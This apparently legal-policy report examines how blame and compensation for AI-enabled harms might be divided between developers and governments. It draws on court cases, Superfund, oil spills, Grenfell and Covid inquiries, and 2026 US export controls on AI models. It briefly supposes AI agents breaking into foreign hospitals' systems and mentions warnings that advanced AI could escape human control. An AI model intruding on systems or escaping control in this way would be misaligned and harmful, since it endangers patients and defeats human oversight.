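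The leading case began at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 an expert report warned the authorities that methane from the tip could explode. Nobody acted on the report, and in April 1993 the methane exploded, burying nearby slum houses in waste. Thirty-nine people died, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. The Turkish courts fined two mayors the equivalent of less than ten euros each.

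In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk, and a gas-extraction system could have reduced it without an excessive burden on the state. The court answered Turkey's argument that the family had built their home illegally by noting that officials had tolerated the settlement for years. It also held that states must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, and that Turkey had further failed to protect life by punishing the mayors only trivially.

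The hospital example closely resembles this case because the ministry also ignored a specific warning. If patients died in the attack, their families would have a good claim against a European state, even if the law of negligence gave them none. They wouldn't have to prove that the repair would certainly have saved the patients, because the court usually asks whether reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome. That test is easier to meet than the one the night watchman's widow failed in *Barnett*.

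In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025), the court extended this protection to a danger whose effects were less certain. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste in a part of Campania, in southern Italy, that is home to about 2.9 million people. The court found that Italy had known about the pollution for years and responded too slowly. It did not require each resident to prove that the pollution had made them ill, and it did not accept scientific uncertainty about the exact effects as an excuse for inaction. It gave Italy two years to draw up a strategy for dealing with the pollution and to set up an independent monitoring body and a public source of information.

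After the Italian case, governments cannot excuse neglecting AI by saying that experts still disagree about the danger. But in that case the pollution already existed, in an area officials had mapped. A general warning that advanced AI could escape human control does not identify a comparable risk to any particular group of people. The court would have stronger grounds for holding a government responsible if a ministry knew that attackers were using AI against its hospitals and did nothing for years.

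The Convention also has practical limits. It binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which do not include the United States, where most leading developers are based. Claimants must normally try their own country's courts first. The duty is strongest for threats to life and weaker under the right to private life, which would cover a leak of patients' records. The court rules only against states, so it cannot decide how much the developer should pay.

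### Duties between states

A government may also have duties to people in other countries. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, stated that a country can break international law by failing to take appropriate action against greenhouse gas emissions, including by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising the industry. When private companies produce the emissions, the state is responsible for failing to use due diligence in regulating them, not for the emissions themselves.

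The opinion also covers cases where many countries contribute to the same harm, which is likely to happen with AI too. An injured country can hold each responsible country to account for its own failure, but to get compensation it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that failure and its loss.

This reasoning applies to AI only by analogy, because the court was interpreting climate treaties and a long-standing duty to prevent serious environmental damage across borders. Its opinion is also not binding. A closer precedent may be the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the court held that a country must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other countries. If a country knew that a developer's AI agents were breaking into foreign hospitals' computer systems from its territory and let them continue, the injured country could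 rely on that principle. The patients could not bring the claim themselves, because only states can be parties to cases before the court.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover AI companies more directly because they apply to every business. They give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies a responsibility to respect human rights and to help repair harm they cause or contribute to. According to the official commentary, the company's responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own duty, and does not reduce that duty. Neither a developer nor a ministry can therefore use the other's carelessness or weak regulation as an excuse, which applies Zimmerman's point about blame as a rule. But the principles are not a treaty, and no court can hold anyone liable for breaking them.

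### How a government adds to its share

The United States took a much more active part in AI releases in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got access. The order stated that nothing in that part of it authorised mandatory licensing, and the legal website Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a law authorising it.

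Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company said it could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reported.

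US officials lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a launch. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for a broad release.

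Several commentators concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Approving a release makes a government more responsible for what follows, because it can no longer claim it lacked the knowledge or power to intervene. Suppose attackers had used Fable 5 against the hospitals in August. The government had helped test the model's safeguards before launch, withdrawn the model over security fears and then allowed it back, so it would have shared in the decision to accept that risk. But approval adds to a government's blame only for the dangers it examined. The order's tests cover cyber abilities, and passing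 a model on those would not make officials responsible for its medical advice.

The government's legal exposure has hardly grown. The order includes a standard clause saying that it creates no right enforceable against the United States, though this doesn't cancel claims under other laws. The larger obstacle is the discretionary function exception. The Berkovitz family could get past it by pointing to a published, mandatory rule that officials had broken when they licensed the polio vaccine. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in October that the AI framework was still unpublished, so victims would struggle to show that officials had broken a mandatory rule in it.

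A government also bears more responsibility when it removes protections that others provide without providing its own. The June order builds on a December 2025 order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*. The Justice Department has also joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress or a court could set such a law aside.

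If that happened, the federal government could hardly claim to be a bystander, because it would have removed a protection, not just failed to provide one. Its added share of responsibility should cover only the harms that the lost law would have prevented. Ending Colorado's rules on discrimination might make the federal government partly responsible for unfair hiring, but not for the attack on the hospitals. If Congress replaced weak local rules with stricter national ones, overriding the local rules would reduce its blame.

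The most serious case is when a government presses a company to remove a safeguard. Anthropic had tried to limit how the military could use its models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June controls were part of the same feud, though the government cited national security. Whatever the motive, the episode shows other developers that refusing an official demand can harm a company.

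If a developer gave in to such pressure and the missing safeguard led to harm, the government would be to blame for an act rather than an omission, as the Agent Orange companies argued it was in their case. The developer's blame would depend on how hard it was to refuse. A developer threatened with criminal penalties, as Thompson was, would have a much stronger excuse than one that risked losing a contract.

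### Should approval protect the developer?

In American law, federal approval of a medicine or medical device protects the manufacturer from some lawsuits but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during an operation on a patient's heart. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a type of review that took an average of 1,200 hours. The Supreme Court barred the claim because a statute ruled out state requirements that differed from the federal ones. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court upheld the musician's award of more than $6 million. No statute barred the claim, and the Court noted that the FDA had limited resources and that manufacturers knew more about their own drugs.

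AI in 2026 looks much more like the second case. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, the government gets early access for up to 30 days, and Congress has not passed a law that makes approval a defence. Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how little the tests could guarantee. It says that the government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, but that probably no company could make safeguards impossible to bypass.

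Some protection for developers may be reasonable, because a developer that discloses everything, follows the regulator's instructions and is then held liable for doing so has little reason to cooperate next time. This protection could sensibly be limited, as in the contractor defence, to companies that told the government about every hazard they knew of. Approval could also count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the developer took reasonable care over the particular risk officials examined.

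A rule more generous to developers would leave victims worse off unless the government paid the share that developers no longer owed. Suppose officials had approved the model in the hospital example, and a court therefore cut the developer's share of the $100 million loss from 60% to 30%. If the state is immune and each party owes only its own share, the patients' uncompensated loss rises from $40 million to $70 million. A legislature that wants approval to protect developers should waive the state's immunity for the same harms or set up a fund to compensate victims.

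Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants similar powers, with mandatory disclosure and court review. These proposals would make it easier to hold governments as well as developers to account, because officials could be judged against published standards.

### Inquiries and elections

A public inquiry can sometimes hold a government to account when courts can't. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 people in Britain with HIV or hepatitis C. The Infected Blood Inquiry reported in May 2024 that much of the harm had been avoidable and that officials had hidden the truth. Later that year the government set aside £11.8 billion for compensation. British law bars public inquiries from ruling on civil or criminal liability, so the compensation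 resulted from political pressure rather than a judgment, as it did after Texas City.

Inquiries can examine the policy choices that judges avoid, and they can consider a company and a ministry together. But they are slow, and many of the infected patients had died before the report came out. Governments also usually decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it covers and whether to follow its advice. An inquiry into an AI harm would need the power to demand a developer's internal tests as well as the ministry's emails, and a foreign developer might refuse.

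Elections are quicker but give governments little reason to prepare. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A health minister who paid for the $3 million repair could likewise expect to win no votes for preventing an attack.

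A political response to a disaster can repair the system without compensating the victims, as happened in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The head of the federal emergency agency resigned within weeks, and the government later spent about $14 billion on stronger flood defences for the area, but it paid no damages to the people who had sued over the shipping channel.

Voters also need to know what their government did. If the rules for testing AI models are secret, voters can see that an attack has shut a hospital, but not that an official tested the model the attackers used and allowed its release. Several US senators wrote to the administration to ask about the unpublished AI framework, and the Center for American Progress urged Congress to hold hearings before a harm occurs.

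## How have clean-up costs been split between companies and governments?

Companies and governments have often shared the blame for contaminated land, unsafe water and dangerous buildings. Governments have paid part of the clean-up costs in several cases, usually because they had run operations themselves or because politicians chose to pay, and rarely just because they had regulated badly.

### How Superfund works

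After Americans learned in the late 1970s of severely contaminated places such as Love Canal in New York, Congress passed a law in 1980, usually called Superfund, that makes the parties connected with such a site pay to clean it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) lists four liable groups: the site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the dumping took place, the businesses that arranged to dispose of the waste, and the hauliers that chose the site. Federal agencies can also be liable. An agency that runs a contaminated military base has to pay for the clean-up out of its own budget.

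Liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was not careless. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the programme, warns companies in its guide *Superfund Liability* that following industry standards is no excuse. Liability also covers dumping before 1980. The aim is to charge everyone involved in the pollution before turning to taxpayers. Strict liability also removes the need to prove carelessness decades later, which would often be impossible. A company can escape liability by proving that an unconnected third party was the sole cause of the leak, but only if the company took precautions against that party's foreseeable actions.

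Liability is also usually joint and several, so EPA can make one company pay to clean up the whole site. Chemicals from different factories mix in the ground, so nobody can tell whose solvent reached a well. EPA does not have to show that a particular company's waste leaked, only that the site contains waste of the type the company sent there. A company can limit what it owes by proving that the harm is divisible and that there is a reasonable basis for dividing it.

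Companies that have paid can then claim contribution from the others. Under the statute, judges divide the cost by "equitable factors". Most judges start with the six Gore factors, named after Al Gore, then a congressman. These are whether each party's waste can be told apart, how much there was, how toxic it was, how involved the party was in producing and handling it, how much care the party took, and how well it cooperated with officials. Some judges add the Torres factors, which include culpability, benefit from the disposal and ability to pay. These factors are close to the links in Miller's connection theory and, as in that theory, no rule fixes how much each one counts.

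### Who pays the orphan share

EPA's *Incentives for Negotiating Superfund Settlements* gives the example of a site with ten liable parties, one of them insolvent. The insolvent party's tenth of the cost is the orphan share, and EPA can make the nine solvent parties pay it. If the clean-up cost $90 million, each would owe $10 million instead of $9 million.

Since 1996 EPA has offered to absorb some of the orphan share when companies agree to do the clean-up work. According to EPA's *Orphan Share Superfund Reform Questions and Answers* (2001), the agency gives up part of its claim for its own costs, up to a cap, and pays the companies no cash. The offer rewards companies that cooperate, while those that refuse to settle can still end up paying for everything.

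If no solvent party exists, a trust fund pays, and the state where the site lies has to contribute. Taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income originally supplied most of the fund's money, but they expired at the end of 1995, and ordinary taxpayers gradually took over the funding. Congress brought back the taxes on chemicals and oil from July 2022. The Congressional Research Service describes a long argument about whether these taxes are fair. Supporters see them as insurance against polluters going bankrupt, while opponents object that they also fall on companies that never polluted anything.

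Taxpayers can pay most of a clean-up's cost even when some of the liable parties are solvent. A company in Arvin, California, spilled farm chemicals for years and then became insolvent. Two railway companies owned part of the land. The trial judge multiplied the railways' share of the site's area (19%) by the share of the time they had leased it out (45%) and the share of the contamination due to chemicals spilled there (about two-thirds). This came to about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. In 2009 the US Supreme Court upheld that figure and ruled that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, was not liable. The federal and state governments, which had spilled nothing, were left with most of the cost.

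### Fuel for the Second World War

Governments have also paid clean-up costs as polluters. During the Second World War, US officials told the companies that later became part of Exxon to produce as much aviation fuel as possible at Baytown, Texas, and Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Exxon later sued the government for a share of the clean-up costs, saying it had spent about $77 million by the end of 2014 on contamination linked to the war.

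The trial judge, Rosenthal (2020), in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. United States of America*, first assigned the waste to the years that had produced it. The next steps were to separate war production from civilian production, and to account for waste treatment that the war had delayed. Only then did the judge weigh the equitable factors. Both sides' experts used this method, with very different results:

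| Government's share of past costs | Exxon's proposal | Government's proposal | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baytown refinery | 29.67% | 2.36% | 24.67% |
| Baytown explosives works and nearby tanks | 36.54% | 1.86% | 36.54% |
| Baton Rouge refinery | 19.4% | 0.46% | 14.4% |

Much of the gap came from a disagreement about what counted as a war product. A refinery cannot make aviation fuel without also making other fuels. Exxon counted all the fuel as war production, while the government's expert classed more than half of it as civilian. The judge sided with Exxon but took five percentage points off the government's share at each refinery, mainly because Exxon had run the refineries. The award came to $20,328,670.

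The method is not precise enough to justify the decimals. Exxon's expert first assumed a government share of 60% for war production, then lowered it to 40% after comparing the case with earlier ones. The judge then subtracted five points. Lord Reed's description of apportionment in a road accident case as "rough and ready" also applies here.

The government was liable because it had owned and helped to run chemical plants beside the refineries, and the court treated each refinery and its chemical plants as one facility. The court had earlier ruled that the government did not operate the refineries themselves, but it still considered the government's wider conduct when dividing the costs. Officials had known that the extra production would create more hazardous waste, and they had withheld the materials and labour needed to treat it. The judge added that taxpayers had benefited from winning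 the war and should help pay for the clean-up. The government had also promised in the wartime contracts to reimburse the companies for new charges arising from fuel production, whereas the Agent Orange manufacturers had no such written promise.

The government might have paid nothing without the chemical plants. Another oil company, Valero, sought a government contribution to clean-up costs at 12 refineries that had worked under similar wartime orders. Officials had told the refineries what to make and for whom, rationed their oil and steel, capped some wages and inspected the sites. A federal appeals court held that none of this made the government an operator (Sutton, 2023, *MRP Properties Company, LLC v. United States*). The refineries' own staff had decided whether to burn, bury or store the waste, and ordinary regulators are not liable under Superfund. A lower court had estimated the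 cost at up to $50 million per refinery, according to SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2024 (Mealey's, 2024, *Supreme Court Won't Hear CERCLA Case Regarding World War II Era Pollution*).

This result is hard on Valero, because steel rationing had delayed repairs and caused more leaks. But the appeals court worried that liability would have no clear limit, since every wartime industry used steel and electricity regulators also tell companies whom to supply and how. Sutton contrasted the refineries with a mine where the US Forest Service had told the company how to design its waste dumps and where to put them. In that case the government did count as an operator.

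The same test would distinguish the ways governments deal with AI. When the Commerce Department restricted who could use Anthropic's models in June 2026, it acted much like the wartime officials who told refineries whom to supply. An agency that dictated the design of a model's safeguards would be closer to the Forest Service. Britain's AISI, which ran Mythos 5 in its own tests, would clearly be an operator. So would the health ministry in the hospital example, at least for the network, because the ministry decided when to repair it.

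### The Deepwater Horizon spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The resulting lawsuits had more than 100,000 named claimants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). The judge held BP 67% responsible, the rig's owner Transocean 30% and the cement contractor Halliburton 3%, as reported in AFP's *US judge finds BP 'grossly negligent' in 2010 oil spill* (2014).

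These shares add up to 100% without the government because the judge was dividing fault only among the companies on trial, and the government was in court as a claimant. The shares therefore do not show whether the regulator had done its job. A national commission had reported in January 2011 that the regulator lacked the resources and technical expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. The rig's crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed, and federal rules at the time did not require that test or explain how to do it.

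If the judge had assigned the regulator 10% of the blame and kept the companies' shares in the same proportion, BP's share would have fallen to about 60%. Leaving the regulator out did not harm the victims, because BP could afford to pay. BP put $20 billion into a fund for claims in 2010 and agreed in 2015 to pay $20.8 billion to settle with the federal government and five states. The government reorganised the regulator, which had been collecting oil revenue while policing safety, but nobody made the regulator contribute to the damages.

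### Flint's water

In Flint, Michigan, the government paid most of the bill. In April 2014, under a state-appointed manager, the city began taking its drinking water from the local river without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. A task force appointed by the governor concluded in 2016 that the state's environmental agency was primarily responsible.

A federal judge approved a settlement of $626.25 million in November 2021. Michigan provided $600 million, the city $20 million through its insurance, a hospital $5 million and a local engineering firm $1.25 million. Two larger engineering firms did not join the settlement. One, which had helped prepare the water plant for the change, later settled for $8 million. The other, Veolia, which the city had hired in 2015 to advise on its water, agreed in 2024 and 2025 to pay more than $75 million while denying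 that it was to blame. The state's share of the total is more than four-fifths.

Settlements reflect what each party will pay to avoid a trial, so these figures are a poor measure of blame. A trial of the two larger engineering firms had ended in 2022 without a verdict. But Michigan had good reasons to settle, because its appointees had run the city and a federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that residents could sue state and city officials for violating their constitutional right to bodily integrity.

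The federal government paid nothing towards these settlements. It was further from the decisions than Michigan, which regulated the water supply and, through its managers, also operated it. EPA was only a regulator, though its inspector general found that it had enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, seven months before it did.

### England's unsafe cladding

In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed the fire on decades of failure by central government and the construction industry. It found that manufacturers had been systematically dishonest about the fire safety of their products. The government had seen similar panels burn violently in a test in 2001, but kept the results confidential and did not tighten its guidance.

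The inquiry could not decide who should pay to repair thousands of other buildings. At first, many of the bills went to flat owners, who had neither made nor approved the cladding. A 2022 law protected most of these owners in taller buildings and let people sue over defects up to 30 years old. Large developers also signed contracts to repair buildings they had worked on.

In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported an estimated total clean-up cost of £16.6 billion. The government planned to cap the taxpayers' contribution at £5.1 billion, or about 31%, and to raise £3.4 billion, or about 20%, through a levy on new homes. The rest would come from developers, building owners and social landlords. The levy, which began in October 2026, has the same weakness as the Superfund taxes, because builders have to pay it even if they never used dangerous cladding.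 The manufacturers had no comparable scheme to pay into, despite the inquiry's findings about them.

Ministers, not a court, determined the taxpayers' 31% share. They set a limit on public spending and looked for others who could cover the rest. This got money to some buildings without years of litigation, but the split is a poor guide to how much the government was to blame. Tenants may also pay through their social landlords, whose income comes largely from rent.

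### Oil spills and the 2006 principles

Countries that expect accidents can agree beforehand on who pays first. Under the international conventions on tanker spills, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit based on the ship's size and must carry insurance. If the shipowner's payment doesn't cover the damage, an international fund pays further compensation, financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. The United States has its own fund, financed mainly by a tax on oil.

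When a compensation fund's limit is too low to cover the damage, victims bear the rest of the loss. When the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available under the international oil-spill conventions, but Spanish courts later put the damage at around €1.5 billion. Many countries have since joined a supplementary fund with a much higher limit.

Under the tanker conventions, a government's negligence fully excuses the shipowner only if it was the sole cause of the damage and concerned the maintenance of lights or other navigational aids. In 1977 the Soviet tanker Tsesis struck a rock near Stockholm that was missing from the official chart, although Swedish officials had known about it for years. Sweden's Supreme Court cleared the shipowner, and the state could not recover its clean-up costs. This is a rare case of a government bearing a loss because it failed to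 pass on a warning. The closest AI equivalent might be a public list of software vulnerabilities that left out one already known to the agency publishing it.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed a similar order of payment for hazardous activities that cause damage in other countries. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. Industry funds should add to this where appropriate. If these sources are not enough, the state where the activity took place should make sure that more money is available. The state has this duty even if it did nothing wrong, so victims can seek compensation from these sources before the question of blame is settled.

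The principles are not binding and would be awkward to apply to AI. They were written for activities with physical consequences, such as running chemical plants, and they define the operator as whoever was in command or control when the accident happened. A developer that runs a model on its own servers might fit that definition, but the definition would be much harder to apply to a developer whose model someone else had downloaded and altered.

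### What carries over to AI

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reviews compensation schemes for nuclear accidents, vaccines and other risks, and concludes that strict liability and shared funds could be useful for AI too. But clean-up schemes depend on conditions that many AI harms do not meet.

One is that somebody can measure the damage. Superfund mostly pays for work that contractors carry out and invoice. It does not compensate people who fall ill, so they have to sue under other laws. Such a scheme would suit the cost of rebuilding the hospital network's computers, but the patients' injuries would need a separate one. Tran also lists slow harms, such as biased decisions and cultural erosion, which are hard to price and to attribute to any one party.

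Contaminated land also stays in one place and has an owner. The same is true of a hacked hospital, but not of a flaw in a widely used model. Tran points out that companies in many countries build products on the same underlying model, so one fault can cause different harms in many places at once. Officials could not deal with those harms by working through a list of sites.

Superfund's rules partly address harms that nobody can trace to a single company. Suppose the attackers in the hospital example had used three developers' models to search for weaknesses, and nobody could tell which model had found the way in. If AI law copied Superfund's rule about waste of the same type, each developer could be liable for the whole $100 million once the patients showed that the attackers had used its model for that kind of search. Leaving the ministry aside, three equally responsible developers would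 pay $33.3 million each. If one was bankrupt, the other two would pay $50 million each.

The rule is harsh on a developer whose model found nothing, but without it the patients would get no compensation from anyone. It would also require records of who used which model. A developer that runs its own model can keep these records, but it will have none for someone who downloads a model and uses it privately.

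Legislators would also have to add developers to the list of liable parties. Superfund holds liable those who own a site or dispose of waste, not those who sell a useful product. Shell escaped liability at Arvin even though it knew that deliveries of its chemicals often led to spills. A developer that knows some customers will misuse its model could similarly argue that it was only selling a useful product.

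A shared fund matters most when the responsible parties cannot pay. BP could cover a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars, but the chemical distributor in Arvin could not pay to clean up one small site. The AI industry has companies at both extremes, and Tran warns that small firms building on other companies' models may be unable to bear the liability. The Superfund taxes show that an industry fund also needs a lasting source of income, or taxpayers will have to cover the shortfall.

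Public money is easier to justify when the government took part in the activity or gained from it. Otherwise, Tran reports, few scholars want states to pay for AI harms in full, because companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses. The judge in the Exxon case reasoned similarly about the benefits of winning the war. By this reasoning, a government that orders a model for its army or runs one in its hospitals should expect to pay for part of the damage. Under Superfund, a government that only regulated badly would pay nothing, even if it deserved much of the blame. Legislators who want it to contribute would have to write that into the law.

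They would also have to make sure the evidence survives. The court in the Exxon case could reconstruct events from the 1940s because it had letters, official histories and aerial photographs. A developer may delete the records of how people used its model long before anyone connects the model to a harm.

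## What do pandemics show about the duty to prepare?

Clean-up schemes determine who pays after a loss. Covid-19 raises the question of what a government owes its citizens before a disaster. Officials had years of warning about pandemics, and no company had put the virus on the market, so most of the argument has been about what governments did.

### The wrong pandemic

Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 can compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence under oath. Hallett (2024) concluded in the inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, that the planning of all four governments in the United Kingdom had "failed their citizens". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. An international index published that year ranked it second, behind the United States.

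Hallett found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid arrived. Britain had no system of testing, contact tracing and isolation that could expand quickly in an emergency. Responsibility for planning was spread over so many bodies that lawyers at the hearings called the charts showing them "spaghetti diagrams".

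The inquiry reasoned about foreseeability much as courts do, by considering the kind of harm rather than its details. Nobody could have predicted this particular virus, but the world had seen four large outbreaks of dangerous diseases since 2002, three of them caused by coronaviruses. An expert witness said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". In 2016 English health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of one coronavirus, MERS. Hallett accepted that influenza deserved priority but faulted planners for neglecting almost everything else. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that Hallett also rejected the defence that Covid was a "black swan", an event too unusual to plan for.

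But the duty to prepare has limits. Two expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed. Preparation uses money that hospitals could spend on patients, and false alarms make people less willing to believe the next warning. The most damaging findings are therefore about failures that had little to do with this virus, such as the outdated strategy and officials' failure to act on lessons from exercises.

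### How the inquiry counted 23,000 deaths

The second report, published in November 2025, covered ministers' decisions during the pandemic. The UK government introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a compulsory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes the response as "too little, too late". It says a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, and that quicker action might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

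The number came from an epidemic model that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London presented in evidence. When the modellers moved the restrictions a week earlier, deaths in the model fell by 48%. The inquiry then subtracted the model's estimate from the actual number of deaths, which must have been about 48,000.

Britain's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, said in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry's executive summary was wrong to say modelling had "established" this reduction, because every model depends on assumptions. Ferguson also confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures forward by a week, so it did not estimate what would have happened if the government had skipped the voluntary stage and imposed a lockdown on 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's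 secretary accepted that "established" was too definite, but replied that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths caused by acting a week late, not of those caused by poor preparation. The two overlap, since a country with more testing would have seen the virus spreading sooner. The inquiry said that better preparation would have saved lives, but did not estimate how many. An inquiry into the hospital attack would also have difficulty estimating the effect of better preparation, because the answer would depend on whether a ministry careful enough to do the repair would also have kept backups.

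Hindsight bias is a danger here too, because ministers had to act without the information later available to the inquiry. Hallett acknowledged that they had faced "unenviable choices", at first without data, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

### Apologies and reforms, but little money

Boris Johnson, prime minister during the pandemic, and the former health secretary Matt Hancock both apologised to bereaved families when they gave evidence in 2023. Reform has been partial. Ministers sidestepped Hallett's most important recommendation, an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for emergencies (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

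The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the second report's recommendations. It had already rewritten its crisis manual, which now recommends two Cabinet committees for a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations. It had also drafted a plan for each catastrophic risk, setting out who would decide what. But it declined to legally require officials to assess how their decisions affect children's rights, saying this could become a box-ticking exercise.

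The findings have not led to a general compensation scheme for bereaved families like the one that followed the infected blood report. One reason may be that the infected blood victims could usually trace their illness to a treatment, whereas no one can tell which of the 48,000 people who died in England would have lived if the lockdown had come earlier. English courts ordinarily ask whether a failure was more likely than not to have caused a death. Families relying only on the share of deaths caused by the delay would therefore all lose if that share were 48% and all win if it were 52%.

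Two women whose fathers died in care homes won a High Court case against the government in 2022. The court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in spring 2020 by allowing hospitals to discharge patients into care homes without advising that they be isolated, even though people without symptoms might be infectious. It rejected the claim that the government had breached the right to life, and the women received no damages.

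### Ischgl

The Austrian ski resort of Ischgl had one of Europe's first large COVID-19 outbreaks. The University of Innsbruck (2022) gave a timeline in its notice of a talk by the claimants' lawyer. On 3 March 2020, a tour guide told two hotels that guests from Iceland had tested positive after going home. Iceland declared the resort a high-risk area two days later, but skiing continued until 13 March, when Austria's chancellor announced that the valley was isolated with immediate effect and visitors left in chaos. More than 6,000 people from 45 countries caught the virus at the resort, according to DW's *Austria not liable for Ischgl ski resort COVID outbreak* (2023).

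One of them was a German resident who arrived on 7 March, visited several bars and fell ill soon after going home. He sued the Austrian state for the authorities' errors (AP, *Court rules Austria can’t be held liable for early COVID infection*, 2023). Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2023), held that the duties in the country's Epidemics Act exist to protect the general public and benefit individuals only indirectly, so he could not recover damages for a breach. Other claimants then withdrew their lawsuits, according to Qatar Tribune's *All lawsuits dropped in Austrian ski resort COVID-19 outbreak*.

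On 5 March the officials' press office said that the Icelanders had caught the virus on the flight home, although two of them were already known to have had symptoms in Ischgl. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported a finding in the litigation that official information about imminent dangers must be correct and complete, and that the information given in Ischgl was not. The claimant still received nothing. Prosecutors had already closed a criminal investigation into five people, four of them local officials, for lack of evidence that anyone had culpably increased the risk (DW, *No charges over Austria ski resort COVID outbreak*, 2021).

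This result depended on whom the statute was meant to protect, so the Austrian court did not need a doctrine of state immunity to reach it. Legislators can specify whom a law protects when they write it. If an AI statute requires a regulator to warn people about dangerous models but doesn't say whether they can sue if the regulator fails to do so, a court may well decide that the duty is owed to the public in general rather than to any individual.

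### Who bore the risk of vaccines

Vaccines do have manufacturers, but governments badly want those companies to keep selling. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a vaccine against whooping cough and two other diseases drove two of its three American makers out of the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress created a programme that pays people injured by routine childhood vaccines, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. Adults who received a covered vaccine, such as a flu shot, can also claim.

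The programme's money comes from a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease it prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. Claimants must go to the programme before suing a manufacturer. They may reject its decision and sue, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot argue the vaccine should have had a safer design.

Covid vaccines came under a different law, from 2005, which protects makers of emergency medical products from nearly all claims except those for wilful misconduct. It has its own compensation programme, which is much less generous:

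| | Childhood vaccine programme | Covid-era programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Funds voted by Congress |
| Time limit for injury claims | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Who decides | Specialist judges in a federal court | Health department officials, with no appeal to a court |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
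| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even if a reasonable claim fails | Not paid |
| Claims filed by mid-2025 | About 28,000 since 1988 | About 14,000 over Covid products |
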